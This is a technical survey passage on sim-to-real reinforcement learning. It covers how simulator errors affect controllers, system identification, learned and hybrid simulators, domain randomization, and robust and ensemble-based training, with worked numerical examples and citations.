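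Now suppose the engineer's estimate is â = a + e. Treating a fitted model as the truth is called certainty equivalence, and here it leads to u = −âx. On the real system this gives

x′ = ax − (a + e)x + w = −ex + w

A fraction e of each deviation remains at the next step, with the opposite sign. The long-run variance v of x satisfies v = e²v + σ_w², so the average cost is σ_w²/(1 − e²), which is 1/(1 − e²) times the optimum.

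| Error e in the estimate of a | Average cost relative to the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 or more | No limit: the system is unstable |

An error of 0.1 in â makes the controller only 1% worse than the optimum, however large a is. This holds even if the system is unstable without control. With a = 1.5, an uncontrolled deviation grows by half at every step, but a controller based on â = 1.6 still comes within 1% of the optimum.

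The simulation lemma does not show this. Suppose e = 0.1 and the state is one standard deviation of the noise away from the target. The absolute difference between the real and simulated distributions of the next state then totals about 0.08. In a problem with bounded rewards and γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.08 would make the usual bound nearly four times the largest possible value.

The extra cost is small because the cost curve is smooth and flat at its minimum. An error of e in the model moves the controller a distance e from the best one, which, for small e, raises the cost by an amount proportional to e². Halving the error therefore cuts the extra cost to about a quarter.

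The example also shows why Δ, the largest value error over all policies, can be misleading. Suppose a poor controller leaves 90% of each deviation in place on the real system, for an average cost of 5.3σ_w². If the simulator's a is too high by 0.05, the same controller leaves 95% in place in the simulator, and its average cost there is 10.3σ_w². Some controllers are even stable on one system and unstable on the other, which makes Δ infinite. But these controllers either perform badly in the simulator too or are far from the simulated optimum, so a search that ends near that optimum avoids them.

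Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved a general result for the linear-quadratic regulator, whose next state is Ax + Bu plus noise. If e is the largest error in the estimates of A and B, and e is small enough, then

extra average cost ≤ C e²

where C depends on the system. Their theorem assumes that inputs also have a cost, so it does not formally cover the scalar example, but the two show the same quadratic growth. It also helps explain why fitted models did so well in Tu and Recht's comparison with policy gradients. With N samples, the error in a fitted model typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the extra cost shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

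The proof requires e to be very small. One version of C contains the factor 200Γ⁹, where Γ is 1 plus the largest of several numbers that describe the size of the system and its best controller. Even with Γ = 2 and a single input, the guarantee applies only to errors below about 0.003. The scalar example tolerates errors a hundred times larger. The theorem therefore reliably describes how the loss shrinks as a model improves, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a particular model is good enough.

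C also grows as the system under the best controller approaches instability. If a fraction ρ of each deviation remains after one step, C contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 1.3 at ρ = 0.5 and about 50 at ρ = 0.99.

When the model is too rough for certainty equivalence to be safe, an engineer can design a controller that stabilizes every system consistent with the data. According to *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022), the known guarantees for such robust controllers hold for larger model errors, but their bound on the extra cost shrinks only in proportion to e. Nobody knew whether this slower rate was unavoidable or resulted from a weakness in the proofs.

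### What decides the size of the loss

The missing-breakdowns example differs from the scalar controller example mainly in whether the system recovers from an error. A broken machine produces no reward for the rest of the episode, so leaving breakdowns out of the simulator loses more reward when the horizon is longer. In the controlled system each deviation decays, and the performance lost per step stays the same however long the system runs.

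Feedback often determines how far a simulator's error pushes the real system from its simulated path. Suppose the simulated system follows x′ = 1.1x + u, and the real one also receives a small constant push d at every step. If the controller calculates all its inputs in advance and never measures x again, the real path will be about 57d away from the simulated path after 20 steps. If it instead measures x at every step and applies u = −0.6x, half of the existing deviation disappears each time, and the same simulator error never moves the paths more than 2d apart.

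The distance version of the lemma expresses this in general. Suppose that under the policy, any gap between two states shrinks to a fraction λ of itself at each step, and that the reward changes by at most ℓ points per unit of distance. Then L is at most ℓ/(1 − γλ), and the value error is at most

γℓd / ((1 − γ)(1 − γλ))

At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γλ) is about 2 when gaps halve at each step and 100 when they stay the same size, so strong feedback removes one of the lemma's two factors of the horizon. If gaps grow by more than about 1% a step, the formula gives no finite limit.

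The formula also requires smooth rewards and dynamics. Gradual changes in friction may slow a robot slightly, but a small error in the position of a step can make it fall, which ends the episode before feedback can correct the mistake.

A stability margin is the amount of error a controlled system can absorb before it becomes unstable. In the scalar example, the margin is 1 for the best controller but only 0.1 for the one that leaves 90% of each deviation in place. Policies that use a machine's full capacity tend to have little margin. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model batteries, whose voltage drops under load, reducing the force a motor can produce. A robot walking slowly may have force to spare, but one making its highest possible jump does not. Training in a simulator rewards the highest score, so it can push a policy toward such limits unless the designer penalizes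 the policy for approaching them.

The last factor is the range of policies the search considers. A wider range may include a better policy, but it also gives the search more simulator errors to exploit. A bank that lets RL make only small adjustments to its existing hedging rule limits both the potential improvement and the potential damage. If the bank instead lets a large neural network choose any trade, it needs a simulator that is accurate even for trades nobody has made.

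## Building and fitting the simulator

The less an engineer knows about how a system works, the more real data it takes to build a simulator of it. A simulator built from equations needs the least data, because the equations already describe most of the system's behavior. A hybrid, which adds a learned correction to the equations, needs more, and a simulator learned entirely from recordings needs the most.

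### Three kinds of simulator

An engineer could account for friction on a real track by adding a friction term to the cart-pole equations, recording the cart for a minute, and adjusting the friction constant until the simulated motion matches the recording. Engineers call this system identification. It works only for effects that the equations include, so if a loose cable drags on the cart at one end of the track, no friction constant will reproduce the drag.

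A neural network trained on recorded states, actions and next states could learn the effect of the cable. But it would also have to learn gravity and inertia from the same recordings, and it could be badly wrong in states the cart never visited. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) describes this trade-off for robots, where methods that assume almost no physics need extensive real-world interaction.

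A hybrid simulator calculates the next state as

s′ = f(s, a; θ) + g(s, a)

where f is the equations with fitted parameters θ, and g is a network trained on the differences between the recorded next states and f's predictions. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend such corrections when the equations rest on a false assumption, such as treating a flexible body as rigid. In one of their examples, a network adds the forces that an aerodynamic model of a fast drone leaves out. Other hybrids correct the action instead, replacing each command with one that makes the equations reproduce the real robot's motion. If training keeps g close to zero where there are few recordings, the hybrid falls back on the equations there. A purely learned simulator has nothing to fall back on.

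### Fitting parameters step by step

System identification begins with choosing which movements to record. Suppose an engineer wants to find a cart's mass m and drag coefficient c. A force F produces an acceleration of (F − cv)/m, where v is the speed. If the engineer always pushes with a force of twice the speed, the acceleration is (2 − c)v/m. A cart with m = 1 and c = 1 then moves exactly like one with m = 1.5 and c = 0.5, so the engineer can't tell them apart however long the recording lasts. But if a policy later pushes the cart from rest with a force of 3, the first cart will accelerate at 3 and the second at 2.

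*Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem using mass and damping. The solution is to record different kinds of movement. A push from rest reveals the mass, because there is no damping force yet. Holding a constant speed reveals the damping, because the acceleration is zero.

Noisy measurements make it hard to separate two parameters whose effects are similar but not identical. If the effects have a correlation of ρ, the variance of each estimate is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the engineer knew the other parameter. At ρ = 0.99 this factor is about 50, so the engineer needs about 50 times as much data for the same precision. Shin and colleagues' method searches for movements that keep the factor small. It divides a ten-second recording into five segments and is designed to make every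 parameter's effect distinct in at least one of them.

To fit the simulator, Bjelonic and colleagues hang the robot in the air, so that no unmeasured contact forces affect its legs, and swing all its joints back and forth at a gradually rising frequency for 20 to 60 seconds. They fit four parameters per joint (inertia, damping, friction and position offset) and one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 parameters for a robot with 12 joints. A program replays the recorded commands in 4,096 copies of the simulator, each with different parameter values, and measures how far the simulated joint positions are from the real ones. It then repeats this with new values near the best sets. The whole fit takes 10 to 24 hours.

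Fitting more parameters can make the result ambiguous. Bjelonic and colleagues do not fit the gains, which set how strongly the motors correct a position error, because scaling the gains, inertia and damping together would produce the same motion. Even without this ambiguity, a fitted parameter may not equal the physical quantity it is named after. When they tested a single motor on a bench, the fitted inertia was within 2% to 15% of the calculated value, depending on the load. On a complete robot, the fitted inertia of one hip joint was about four times what the motor's rotor and control software would explain. A fitted value can include other effects, so it may be right only for the simulator used to fit it.

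The engineer then has to check the simulator on recordings not used in the fit, preferably of different movements. In a simulated test with known parameters, Shin and colleagues fitted one recording that made it possible to distinguish the effects of two parameters and one that did not. Both fits reproduced their own recordings with errors barely above the noise level, but the second had large parameter errors and predicted a new recording much worse. Bjelonic and colleagues checked one of their fits by more than doubling the gains, and the simulated motion still matched the real motion.

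Finally, the engineer should keep the remaining uncertainty instead of a single best fit. The poor cart recording shows only that m + c = 2. If the engineer writes this down as two separate ranges, 0.5 to 1.5 for each parameter, the ranges will include m = 1.5 with c = 1.5, which the recording rules out. A list of pairs that fit, such as (0.5, 1.5), (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), preserves what the recording showed, and a policy can train on all of them. With many parameters, engineers often calculate the Fisher information matrix,

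F = (1/σ²) Σ JₜᵀJₜ

where Jₜ lists how much each parameter changes the predicted state at time step t, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The inverse of F approximates the variances and covariances of the estimates. It assumes that the equations have the right form, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from missing effects.

Shin and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot with 50 unknown parameters to test how much these choices matter. After each fit, they trained a walking policy in the fitted simulator and ran it on the original robot. Parameter errors are percentages of the range searched.

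| Movements used for the fit | Average parameter error | Falls by the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| No fit (default parameters) | – | 22.4% |
| Ordinary walking commands | 11.2% | 2.6% |
| An earlier method for choosing informative movements | 10.3% | 1.8% |
| Shin and colleagues' method | 7.3% | 0.7% |

Fitting the simulator at all accounted for most of the improvement. The results were weaker on a real humanoid robot, with 60 fitted parameters. The method reduced prediction error on held-out recordings by 14.4%, compared with 11.9% when the simulator was fitted to ordinary movements, so most of the error remained either way. The reported improvement in controlling the real robot was limited, possibly because too few of the parameters could be identified from its onboard sensors, or because the equations lack some effects that a learned correction might supply.

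### How much a learned generator can add

There are no known laws of motion from which to build a market simulator, and price records are short. In *A Data-Driven Market Simulator for Small Data Environments*, Bühler, Horvath and colleagues (2020) point out that about 5,000 days of prices for a leading share index is far less data than most neural networks need. They propose fitting a small generative model, a network that produces new price paths resembling the recorded ones, and using its output to train a larger network, such as one that hedges options.

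The generator can produce as many paths as anyone wants, but it calculates all of them from the same 5,000 days, its designer's assumptions and random numbers. If M is the real market, D the record and G the generated data, then

I(M; G) ≤ I(M; D)

This rule, the data processing inequality, means the generated data can't carry more information about the market than the record does. The designer's assumptions may add true information that the record lacks, but generating more paths doesn't add any more.

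For example, suppose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%. Their average over 5,000 days has a standard error of 0.014 percentage points a day, or about 3.6 points a year. The average of a million generated days would have an apparent standard error of only 0.001 points a day, but it would repeat the error in the original average. A policy trained on those days could learn to profit from an upward trend that arose by chance in the record. The generator also has little data on rare events. If a certain kind of crash happens once in 50 years on average, a 20-year record has about a two-in-three chance of containing none.

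Generated data can still describe the real system better than the recorded data do, if the generator's assumptions are right. Particle physicists call this amplification, as *Forecasting Generative Amplification* (2025) explains. Suppose 100 measurements fall into 20 equally likely ranges. Each range will contain about 5, give or take 2.2, so a typical estimate of its probability will be off by about 44%. If the true distribution is smooth, neighboring ranges have similar probabilities, and a generator that assumes smoothness can average out some of this noise. In an example from *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (2022) with 100 training points, the first 1,000 generated points were as informative as about 200 real ones, and generating more never raised that to 300.

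A false assumption can make the generated data worse than the recorded data. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) warns that researchers can't simply amplify experimental measurements that they do not fully understand and that probably have unknown features. Market prices fit that description. *An information theoretic limit to data amplification* (Watts, 2024) also finds that amplification does not improve the resolution of the measured variables.

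The strongest reason to use a generator for RL is that RL makes poor use of data. *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics* (2020) argues that generated data can improve an analysis only if the analysis ignores some of the information in the real data, and that the worst analyses have the most to gain. It suggests that physicists are unlikely to benefit much in practice. But an RL method that needs millions of time steps makes very poor use of a 5,000-day record, so it could gain more. A generator can learn patterns in the record, such as the tendency of turbulent days to cluster, and produce enough varied examples of them for RL to learn from.

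The generator still has to accurately reproduce whatever the policy will depend on. *Synthetic Data for Portfolios* (2025) warns that the usual generative models give less weight to what matters for building portfolios, especially long-short ones, which buy some assets and bet against others. Suppose two stocks rise and fall together by about 2% a day, while the difference between them changes by only 0.1%. A generator that doubles the changes in the difference still reproduces each stock's movements almost perfectly. But someone who buys one stock and bets against the other is exposed only to the difference, so their simulated risk would double. The paper suggests testing a generator by training a second copy on its output. If the copy doesn't reproduce a property that the strategy needs, the same method probably can't learn that property from real data either.

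### What a simulator should match

Bühler and colleagues cite a more extreme case from earlier work. Two models of a price can be statistically indistinguishable on any fixed set of dates but imply completely different option prices and hedges, because the price may move differently between those dates. So a simulator can pass a reasonable statistical test and still be useless for its purpose.

Dann and colleagues compare four things that a simulator could match.

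| Target | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of whole trajectories, under every policy | Works for any reward | Infeasible with large or continuous state spaces |
| One-step transitions, in states that relevant policies visit | Measurable from single time steps | Can count harmless and harmful errors alike |
| The value of every relevant policy | Ranks policies correctly | Holds only for the reward it was fitted to |
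| The value of the best policy | Easiest to achieve | May favor a useless policy |

Matching only the value of the best policy is too weak a target. Suppose turning left earns 10 points in reality and turning right earns none, while the simulator swaps these rewards. The best policy earns 10 points in both, but the simulator's best policy earns nothing in reality. Matching trajectories is more than training requires, because it includes details that never affect the reward. Matching the values of relevant policies is closest to what training requires, though engineers may have to refit the simulator if they change the reward.

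Most learned simulators are trained to minimize the average one-step prediction error on recorded data, which can favor a simulator that is worse for training a policy. Suppose a machine produces more when it runs hotter, but shuts down above 90°. Its operators are careful, so only 1% of the recorded minutes are above 90°. Simulator A predicts the next minute's temperature to within 0.1° below 90°, but it doesn't include the shutdown and is off by 20° above 90°. Simulator B includes the shutdown but is off by 1° everywhere. A has the lower average error, at 0.3° compared with 1° for B. But a policy trained in A will run the machine at 95° and cause a shutdown, while a policy trained in B will learn to stay below 90°.

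The average is misleading because the new policy visits different states than the operators did. If a policy visits no state more than κ times as often as the recordings do, its average error is at most κ times the recorded average. A policy that stays above 90° spends 100 times as much of its time there as the operators did, so a recorded average of 0.3° only limits its average error to 30°. Dann and colleagues recommend weighting one-step errors by how often relevant policies visit each state and by how much the error changes the value. They propose looking for the harmful errors directly, because nobody knows those weights before training a policy.

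### Fitting a simulator against an adversary

Dann and colleagues set up a game between a simulator and a policy. The policy is chosen to make the difference between its real value J(π) and its simulated value Ĵ(π) as large as possible, and the simulator is fitted to make that largest difference as small as possible:

min over simulators of [ max over policies π of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ]

Solving this directly would mean measuring the real value of every policy. Dann and colleagues instead limit the difference by adding up one-step errors. Let eₜ be the distance between the real and simulated distributions of the next state at time step t. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the simulated value changes by at most L points per unit of distance, then for every policy

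|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γL E[ e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + … ]

The average is over real episodes. The sum in brackets has the same form as a policy's value, with the simulator's error as the reward, so finding the policy that collects the most error is an ordinary RL problem. If no policy can collect more than 5° of discounted error, and L is 2 points per degree, then every policy's simulated value is within 10 points of its real value.

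Dann and colleagues call the two problems dual, but the theorem gives only an upper bound. The policy that collects the most error doesn't necessarily have the largest value error, because some errors cancel and others don't affect the reward.

The result leads to a method for choosing new real data:

1. Run the current policy on the real system and record what happens.
2. Train a second network, the critic, to give real next states higher scores than simulated ones. The difference in scores estimates the simulator's error.
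3. Adjust the simulator to reduce that difference.
4. Train the policy to reach states where the difference is still large, and repeat.

On the machine, such a policy would soon raise the temperature above 90°, and the next recordings would include the shutdown. If it were rewarded only for finding errors, the policy might also seek out ones that no useful policy would encounter, such as errors in simulating how a robot thrashes after it has fallen. In their policy-training tests, Dann and colleagues therefore rewarded the policy equally for finding errors and for doing the task.

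The first step was to measure prediction accuracy on five simulated control tasks. The initial data contained few examples of situations where the dynamics change sharply, such as contact with the ground.

| Task | State variables | Error in sensitive regions, ordinary fit | Error in sensitive regions, adversarial method | Reduction in sensitive regions | Reduction in average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
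| Pendulum | 3 | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20 times | None (error rose 38%) |
| Reacher | 8 | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55 times | 1.35 times |
| Hopper | 14 | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86 times | 1.47 times |
| Swimmer | 18 | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86 times | 1.53 times |
| HalfCheetah | 23 | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74 times | 1.73 times |

The pendulum result illustrates the trade-off, since its simulator became more accurate where accuracy mattered and less accurate on average. However, the comparison was uneven, because both methods used the initial data but only the adversarial method also collected new data from the neglected regions. New data from those regions might have given the ordinary fit some of the same improvement.

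A second experiment is more convincing because both methods could collect a million time steps. One collected them with the adversarial policy, and the other with a policy that sought only the task reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the two learned simulators. On cart-pole balancing, cart-pole swing-up, pendulum and reacher, the policies from the adversarial method came close to the best possible performance. Policies trained in the other simulator failed on all but one task. The adversarial method's final simulator was an ordinary likelihood fit to the data, so the advantage probably came mostly from better data.

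The tasks were small, and the "real" system in every test was another simulator. A robot could collect a million time steps in hours, but a bank that gets one time step per trading day could never collect that many. The method also has to choose actions on the real system, so it can't improve a simulator built from a fixed price history. Dann and colleagues suggest reweighting existing data in such cases but did not test this. A policy that looks for situations the simulator predicts badly could also easily damage physical equipment.

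### When an accurate simulator makes learning harder

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that a simulator can also be too realistic for the early stages of training. They base this on work with Apollo, a humanoid robot built by Apptronik.

In RL, a robot usually begins exploring by adding random changes to the target positions of its joints. A light robot's first stuttering movements soon turn into quick steps. A heavy robot needs stiffer control to hold itself up, so the same random change demands much more force. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its weight grows 8-fold and the turning force of gravity on its joints grows 16-fold, but the maximum force of its motors grows only about 8-fold. The same random change then takes up twice the share of the motors' capacity. In an accurate simulator, a heavy robot's motors therefore quickly reach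 their limits, and the robot learns little from its attempts.

Morgenstein and colleagues also describe "simulator lock-in". Simulators calculate motion in different ways, so parameters fitted for one may be wrong for another. After months of fitting and checking one simulator, a team may find it impractical to switch, even if another would be better for training.

Their solution uses two simulators. A policy first learns to walk in an idealized one with softer control and no joint friction, delays or force limits. At the same time, a network learns to predict the robot's next position from the current one. A second policy then trains in the accurate simulator, with a reward for following the predicted positions, and runs on the real robot without further training. This worked on Apollo, but the paper does not report how well a policy would do if the same effort went into training it in the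 accurate simulator alone. The second stage still needs a simulator that engineers have carefully fitted to the real robot.

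## Training a policy to tolerate simulator error

Even a carefully fitted simulator leaves some uncertainty about the real system. An engineer can train the policy in many simulators that all fit the data, keep it away from situations the simulator predicts badly, or correct the policy with a little real experience. Making a policy tolerate error usually reduces its performance somewhat, as a small example shows.

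### Three simulators and two actions

Suppose a robot has to push a block onto a target, and it can push hard or softly. An engineer's measurements fit medium friction best but are also consistent with low or high friction. The engineer builds a simulator for each friction level and measures the average score of three policies.

| Policy | Low friction | Medium friction (best fit) | High friction | Average | Lowest |
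|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push hard | 20 | 90 | 80 | 63.3 | 20 |
| Push softly | 100 | 80 | 40 | 73.3 | 40 |
| Toss a coin to decide | 60 | 85 | 60 | 68.3 | 60 |

Nominal training uses only the best-fitting simulator, so it produces the hard push. Average-case training weights the three simulators equally and produces the soft push. Worst-case training maximizes the lowest score and produces the coin toss. Pushing hard more than half the time would lower the score at low friction, and pushing hard less than half the time would lower it at high friction.

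This protection requires giving up some performance. If friction is medium, the coin toss scores 5 points lower than the hard push. Compared with the soft push, the coin toss scores 5 points lower on average, but its lowest score is 60 instead of 40.

The push with the highest average score also depends on how likely each simulator is. If medium friction has a probability of 80% and the others 10% each, the hard push has the highest average, at 82 points compared with 78 for the soft push.

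### Domain randomization

Domain randomization is average-case training over a distribution of simulators. Its objective is

max over policies π of E[ V_ξ(π) ], with ξ drawn from ν

where ξ is a list of simulator parameters such as friction and mass, ν is the distribution the engineer chooses for them, and V_ξ(π) is the policy's value in the simulator with those parameters. The program draws a new ξ before each episode, runs the episode and updates the policy as usual.

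An early success came from computer vision. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects, using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimeters.

Randomization helps most when the original policy is fragile. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested this on a simulated pendulum with a backup controller that takes over when the policy's action looks unsafe. The paper reports that when the pendulum's mass was reduced to 0.7 times its usual value, the backup's activation rate was about 30% for the ordinary policy and zero for one trained on masses from 0.6 to 1.4 times the usual value. Randomization added almost nothing to a policy for a four-rotor drone that was already robust.

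The main difficulty is setting the ranges. If they are too narrow, they may leave out the real system. Wide ranges make learning harder, and the policy may become cautious even on the most likely system. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends identifying the important dynamics as accurately as practical and then randomizing only what remains uncertain. It also warns against implausible combinations of parameters. For the cart whose recording could not separate mass from drag, this means drawing only pairs of mass and drag values that fit the recording.

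Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, calculate the range from the data. They fit the parameters θ to N experiments and then draw uniformly from the region

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ N F (θ − θ̂) ≤ 16 (d + ln(2/δ))

Here θ̂ is the estimate, F is the Fisher information from one experiment, d is the number of parameters, and δ is the accepted chance that the region misses the true system. With one parameter and δ = 0.05, the range extends 8.7 standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with about two for an ordinary 95% interval. The range shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so collecting more data narrows the randomization.

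Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyze another approach, which fits the distribution ν itself to a log of real time steps by maximizing

Σ log E[ P_ξ(s′ ∣ s, a) ], with ξ drawn from ν

The sum covers all recorded steps, so parameters that make the recorded next states likely gain probability. Fickinger and colleagues prove that ν narrows to the true parameters as the log grows, if the simulator can represent the real system and the log contains enough information to tell different parameters apart. The cart recording would fail the second condition.

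Some methods adjust the ranges during training. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes one that changes the distribution until simulated runs match real ones, and another that widens the ranges as the policy improves.

### Identifying the system while acting

A policy with memory can work out which system it is in. Suppose the robot pushes 20 blocks on the same table, and the first push reveals the friction. It can push the first block softly, then use the best push for that friction on the other 19. Over the three simulators, it would average 1,783 points, compared with 1,467 if it always pushed softly and 1,800 if it knew the friction in advance.

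Domain randomization can produce this behavior without the policy being told to identify the friction, because using the first result raises the average reward. The policy needs memory to carry information from one time step to the next, which a recurrent neural network, for example, can provide.

Rapid motor adaptation, which Aljalbout and colleagues describe, trains this ability explicitly. In the simulator, one network compresses the true parameters into a short code, and the policy learns to act using that code. A second network learns to estimate the code from recent states and actions. On the real robot, the true parameters are unknown, so the policy uses the second network's estimate. The method fails if recent movements do not reveal the parameters, or if the real system behaves unlike anything in training and the estimated code is misleading.

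### When randomization transfers in theory

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, treat randomized training as a "latent MDP", in which each episode runs in one of M simulators, chosen at random, and the learner isn't told which. They assume that one of the simulators matches reality and that training finds the policy with the highest average value across them. They then bound how much less reward this policy gets on the real system than the best policy for that system.

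If a policy's shortfall is at most C in every simulator, its average shortfall is also at most C. The randomized policy has the highest average value, so its average shortfall is at most C too. Since no shortfall is negative, the randomized policy's shortfall in any one simulator, including the one that matches reality, is at most M × C. In the 20-block example, pushing the first block softly loses at most 40 points, so the bound is 3 × 40 = 120 points out of a possible 1,600 to 2,000.

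Chen and colleagues then construct policies with a small C, which learn about the system while they act. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the randomized policy's shortfall is at most of order

D √( M³ H log(MH) )

where D limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The average loss per step therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√H. If every two simulators clearly differ in at least one state and action, the total shortfall grows only as a power of log H. Without memory, the policy can't identify the system, and in the worst case the loss per step does not shrink.

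The first bound is informative only for very long episodes. With D = 10 and M = 10, and leaving out the unknown constant, it falls below H, the largest possible loss, only when an episode lasts more than about 1.7 million steps, which is over nine hours at 50 decisions a second.

The system must also be able to recover from mistakes. If a robot can't get up after a fall, one wrong test may lose all the remaining reward, and Chen and colleagues prove that the shortfall can then be proportional to H. For continuous parameters, they also require that the policy have similar values in similar systems, and their bound on the shortfall includes a term divided by the probability, under ν, of systems close to the real one. Doubling the ranges of ten independent parameters can divide that probability by 1,024. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual loss may grow much less, but it is a reason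 to avoid unnecessarily wide ranges.

### Robust training

Robust RL, as *Learning When to Stop* (2026) defines it, seeks a policy that performs well under the worst dynamics in a set chosen in advance. Let U(s, a) be the set of transition probabilities that the engineer considers possible after action a in state s. The robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′ ∣ s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

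A program can solve this by starting with a guess for V. For each state and action, it calculates the expected total under every candidate P and keeps the lowest. It then sets V(s) to the total for the best action and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. With M candidates, each pass takes about M times as much computation as with one simulator.

The equation can be too pessimistic because it uses the worst dynamics for each state and action separately. In the block example, a hard push would be valued at 20 points, based on low friction, and a soft push at 40, based on high friction, so the robot would always push softly. But if the table's friction is fixed, choosing between the two pushes by coin toss earns an average of 60 points whether friction is low or high. In long episodes, the equation can prepare the policy for a sequence of worst cases that no single real system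 could produce.

Searching every set U(s, a) is impractical when the state space is large. Adversarial training approximates the search with a second network, the adversary, which learns to choose disturbances that lower the policy's reward, such as forces on a robot or changes to a simulated price path. The program trains the policy against the current adversary, then trains the adversary against the new policy, and repeats. The designer's limit on the disturbances serves the same purpose as U.

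An adversary that misses a damaging disturbance may make the policy look safer than it is, while one that is too powerful may leave the policy with too little reward to learn anything useful. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, warn that approximate adversaries leave blind spots and can make training unstable or policies overly cautious.

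Some methods fall between average-case and worst-case training. EPOpt, which He and Xu describe, trains on the average of the worst fraction of simulated outcomes. Kim and Sreenath instead use Boltzmann weights to draw more often from simulators where the current policy does badly. In the simplest form, a simulator's weight is proportional to exp(−V/T), where V is the policy's value in that simulator and T is a temperature. For the soft push with T = 20 points, the high-friction simulator would get 84% of the weight, medium friction 11% and low friction 4%. A very high T gives average-case training, and a T close to zero gives worst-case training.

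### Comparing the objectives

Fujinami and colleagues compared nominal, average-case and worst-case controllers for the linear-quadratic regulator, all fitted to the same data. In one of their examples, the state follows x′ = 1.05x + u plus noise, and large inputs are heavily penalized. An engineer who estimates the coefficient as 1.01 instead of 1.05 would choose u = −0.0424x. This controller is unstable on the real system, where each deviation would grow by about 0.8% per step. If the engineer instead designs for 1.10, the top of a range from 0.92 to 1.10, each deviation shrinks by about 14% per step.

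Domain randomization also protects against instability here. If a controller is unstable over a part of the range that has nonzero probability, its average cost is infinite, so minimizing the average cost rules it out.

Fujinami and colleagues also prove that, with enough experiments, the performance gap between each of the three controllers and the optimal one shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of experiments. The slower 1/√N rate in earlier guarantees for worst-case control was therefore a limitation of the proofs. In their simulations of a system with three state variables, the average-case and worst-case controllers stabilized the system with fewer experiments than the nominal one needed. With more data, the average-case controller improved faster than the worst-case one and eventually matched the nominal controller's rate. They have not proved that randomization helps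 when data are scarce, and they assume throughout that the model has the right form.

*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026) tested randomization on a physical cart-pole, where the policy had to swing a hanging pole up until a separate controller could balance it. The first policy, trained without randomization, switched the motor's voltage so violently that it broke a wheel in about two seconds. Xu and Tran then added a filter to smooth the voltage and trained more policies. The table compares success in simulation, under the strongest noise tested, with the result in the laboratory.

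| Randomized parameters | Range | Simulated successes out of 100 | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82 and 83 (two policies) | Failed |
| Three motor parameters | ±5% | 100 | Worked |
| Three motor parameters and friction at the pole's hinge | ±10% | 88 | Failed |
| All physical parameters | ±10% | 88 | Failed |

Training with randomization started with fixed parameters and gradually moved to the full ranges. When Xu and Tran used the full ±10% ranges for four parameters from the start, the policy never succeeded, even in simulation without noise. Without randomization, their model was already accurate enough to train a balancing controller that worked in the laboratory, so wide ranges may have added mostly unrealistic systems. But the successful policy differed from the four-parameter one in the number of parameters, the width of the ranges and the length of the gradual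 phase, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Xu and Tran say this evidence comes from a limited set of tests.

Other comparisons also favor moderate randomization ranges. Hamed and colleagues trained several algorithms without randomization and with ranges of four widths, then tested them in 15 simulators with altered dynamics. Narrow ranges often worked better than no randomization, but wider ones could reduce the gains, and the best width depended on the task and the algorithm. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports that the error in a humanoid's forward speed was 0.35 meters per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with intermediate ones and 0.27 with wide ones, although the researchers had tuned the intermediate ranges for this robot.

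### Ensembles and pessimism

A simulator learned from data may have no friction setting or other parameter to randomize. An engineer can instead train several models, each with different random starting weights or on a different sample of the data. Their predictions will usually agree where there is plenty of data and may differ elsewhere, so the size of the differences gives a rough measure of uncertainty.

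The simplest use is to subtract a penalty from the simulated reward:

penalized reward = R̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where R̂ is the simulated reward, u is the disagreement between the models and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the machine that rarely ran above 90°, suppose five models predict next temperatures of 88°, 93°, 96°, 99° and 104°. The standard deviation of these predictions is 5.4°. With λ = 2 points per degree, the penalty is about 11 points, so the policy will enter this region only if the expected benefit is larger.

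If the penalty is large enough, the penalized value is never higher than the real value, so training raises a lower bound on the policy's real value. When the simulated rewards are correct, Jamieson's equation gives the value error as the discounted sum of γg, where g is the one-step error in the next state's average value. If the penalty λu is at least γ|g| at every state and action, subtracting it removes any overestimate.

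Disagreement measures error only indirectly. If none of the recordings contains a shutdown above 90°, all five models may confidently predict normal running, and the penalty will be close to zero. A very large λ keeps the policy so close to the recorded behavior that the policy can hardly improve. Training and running several models also takes more computation.

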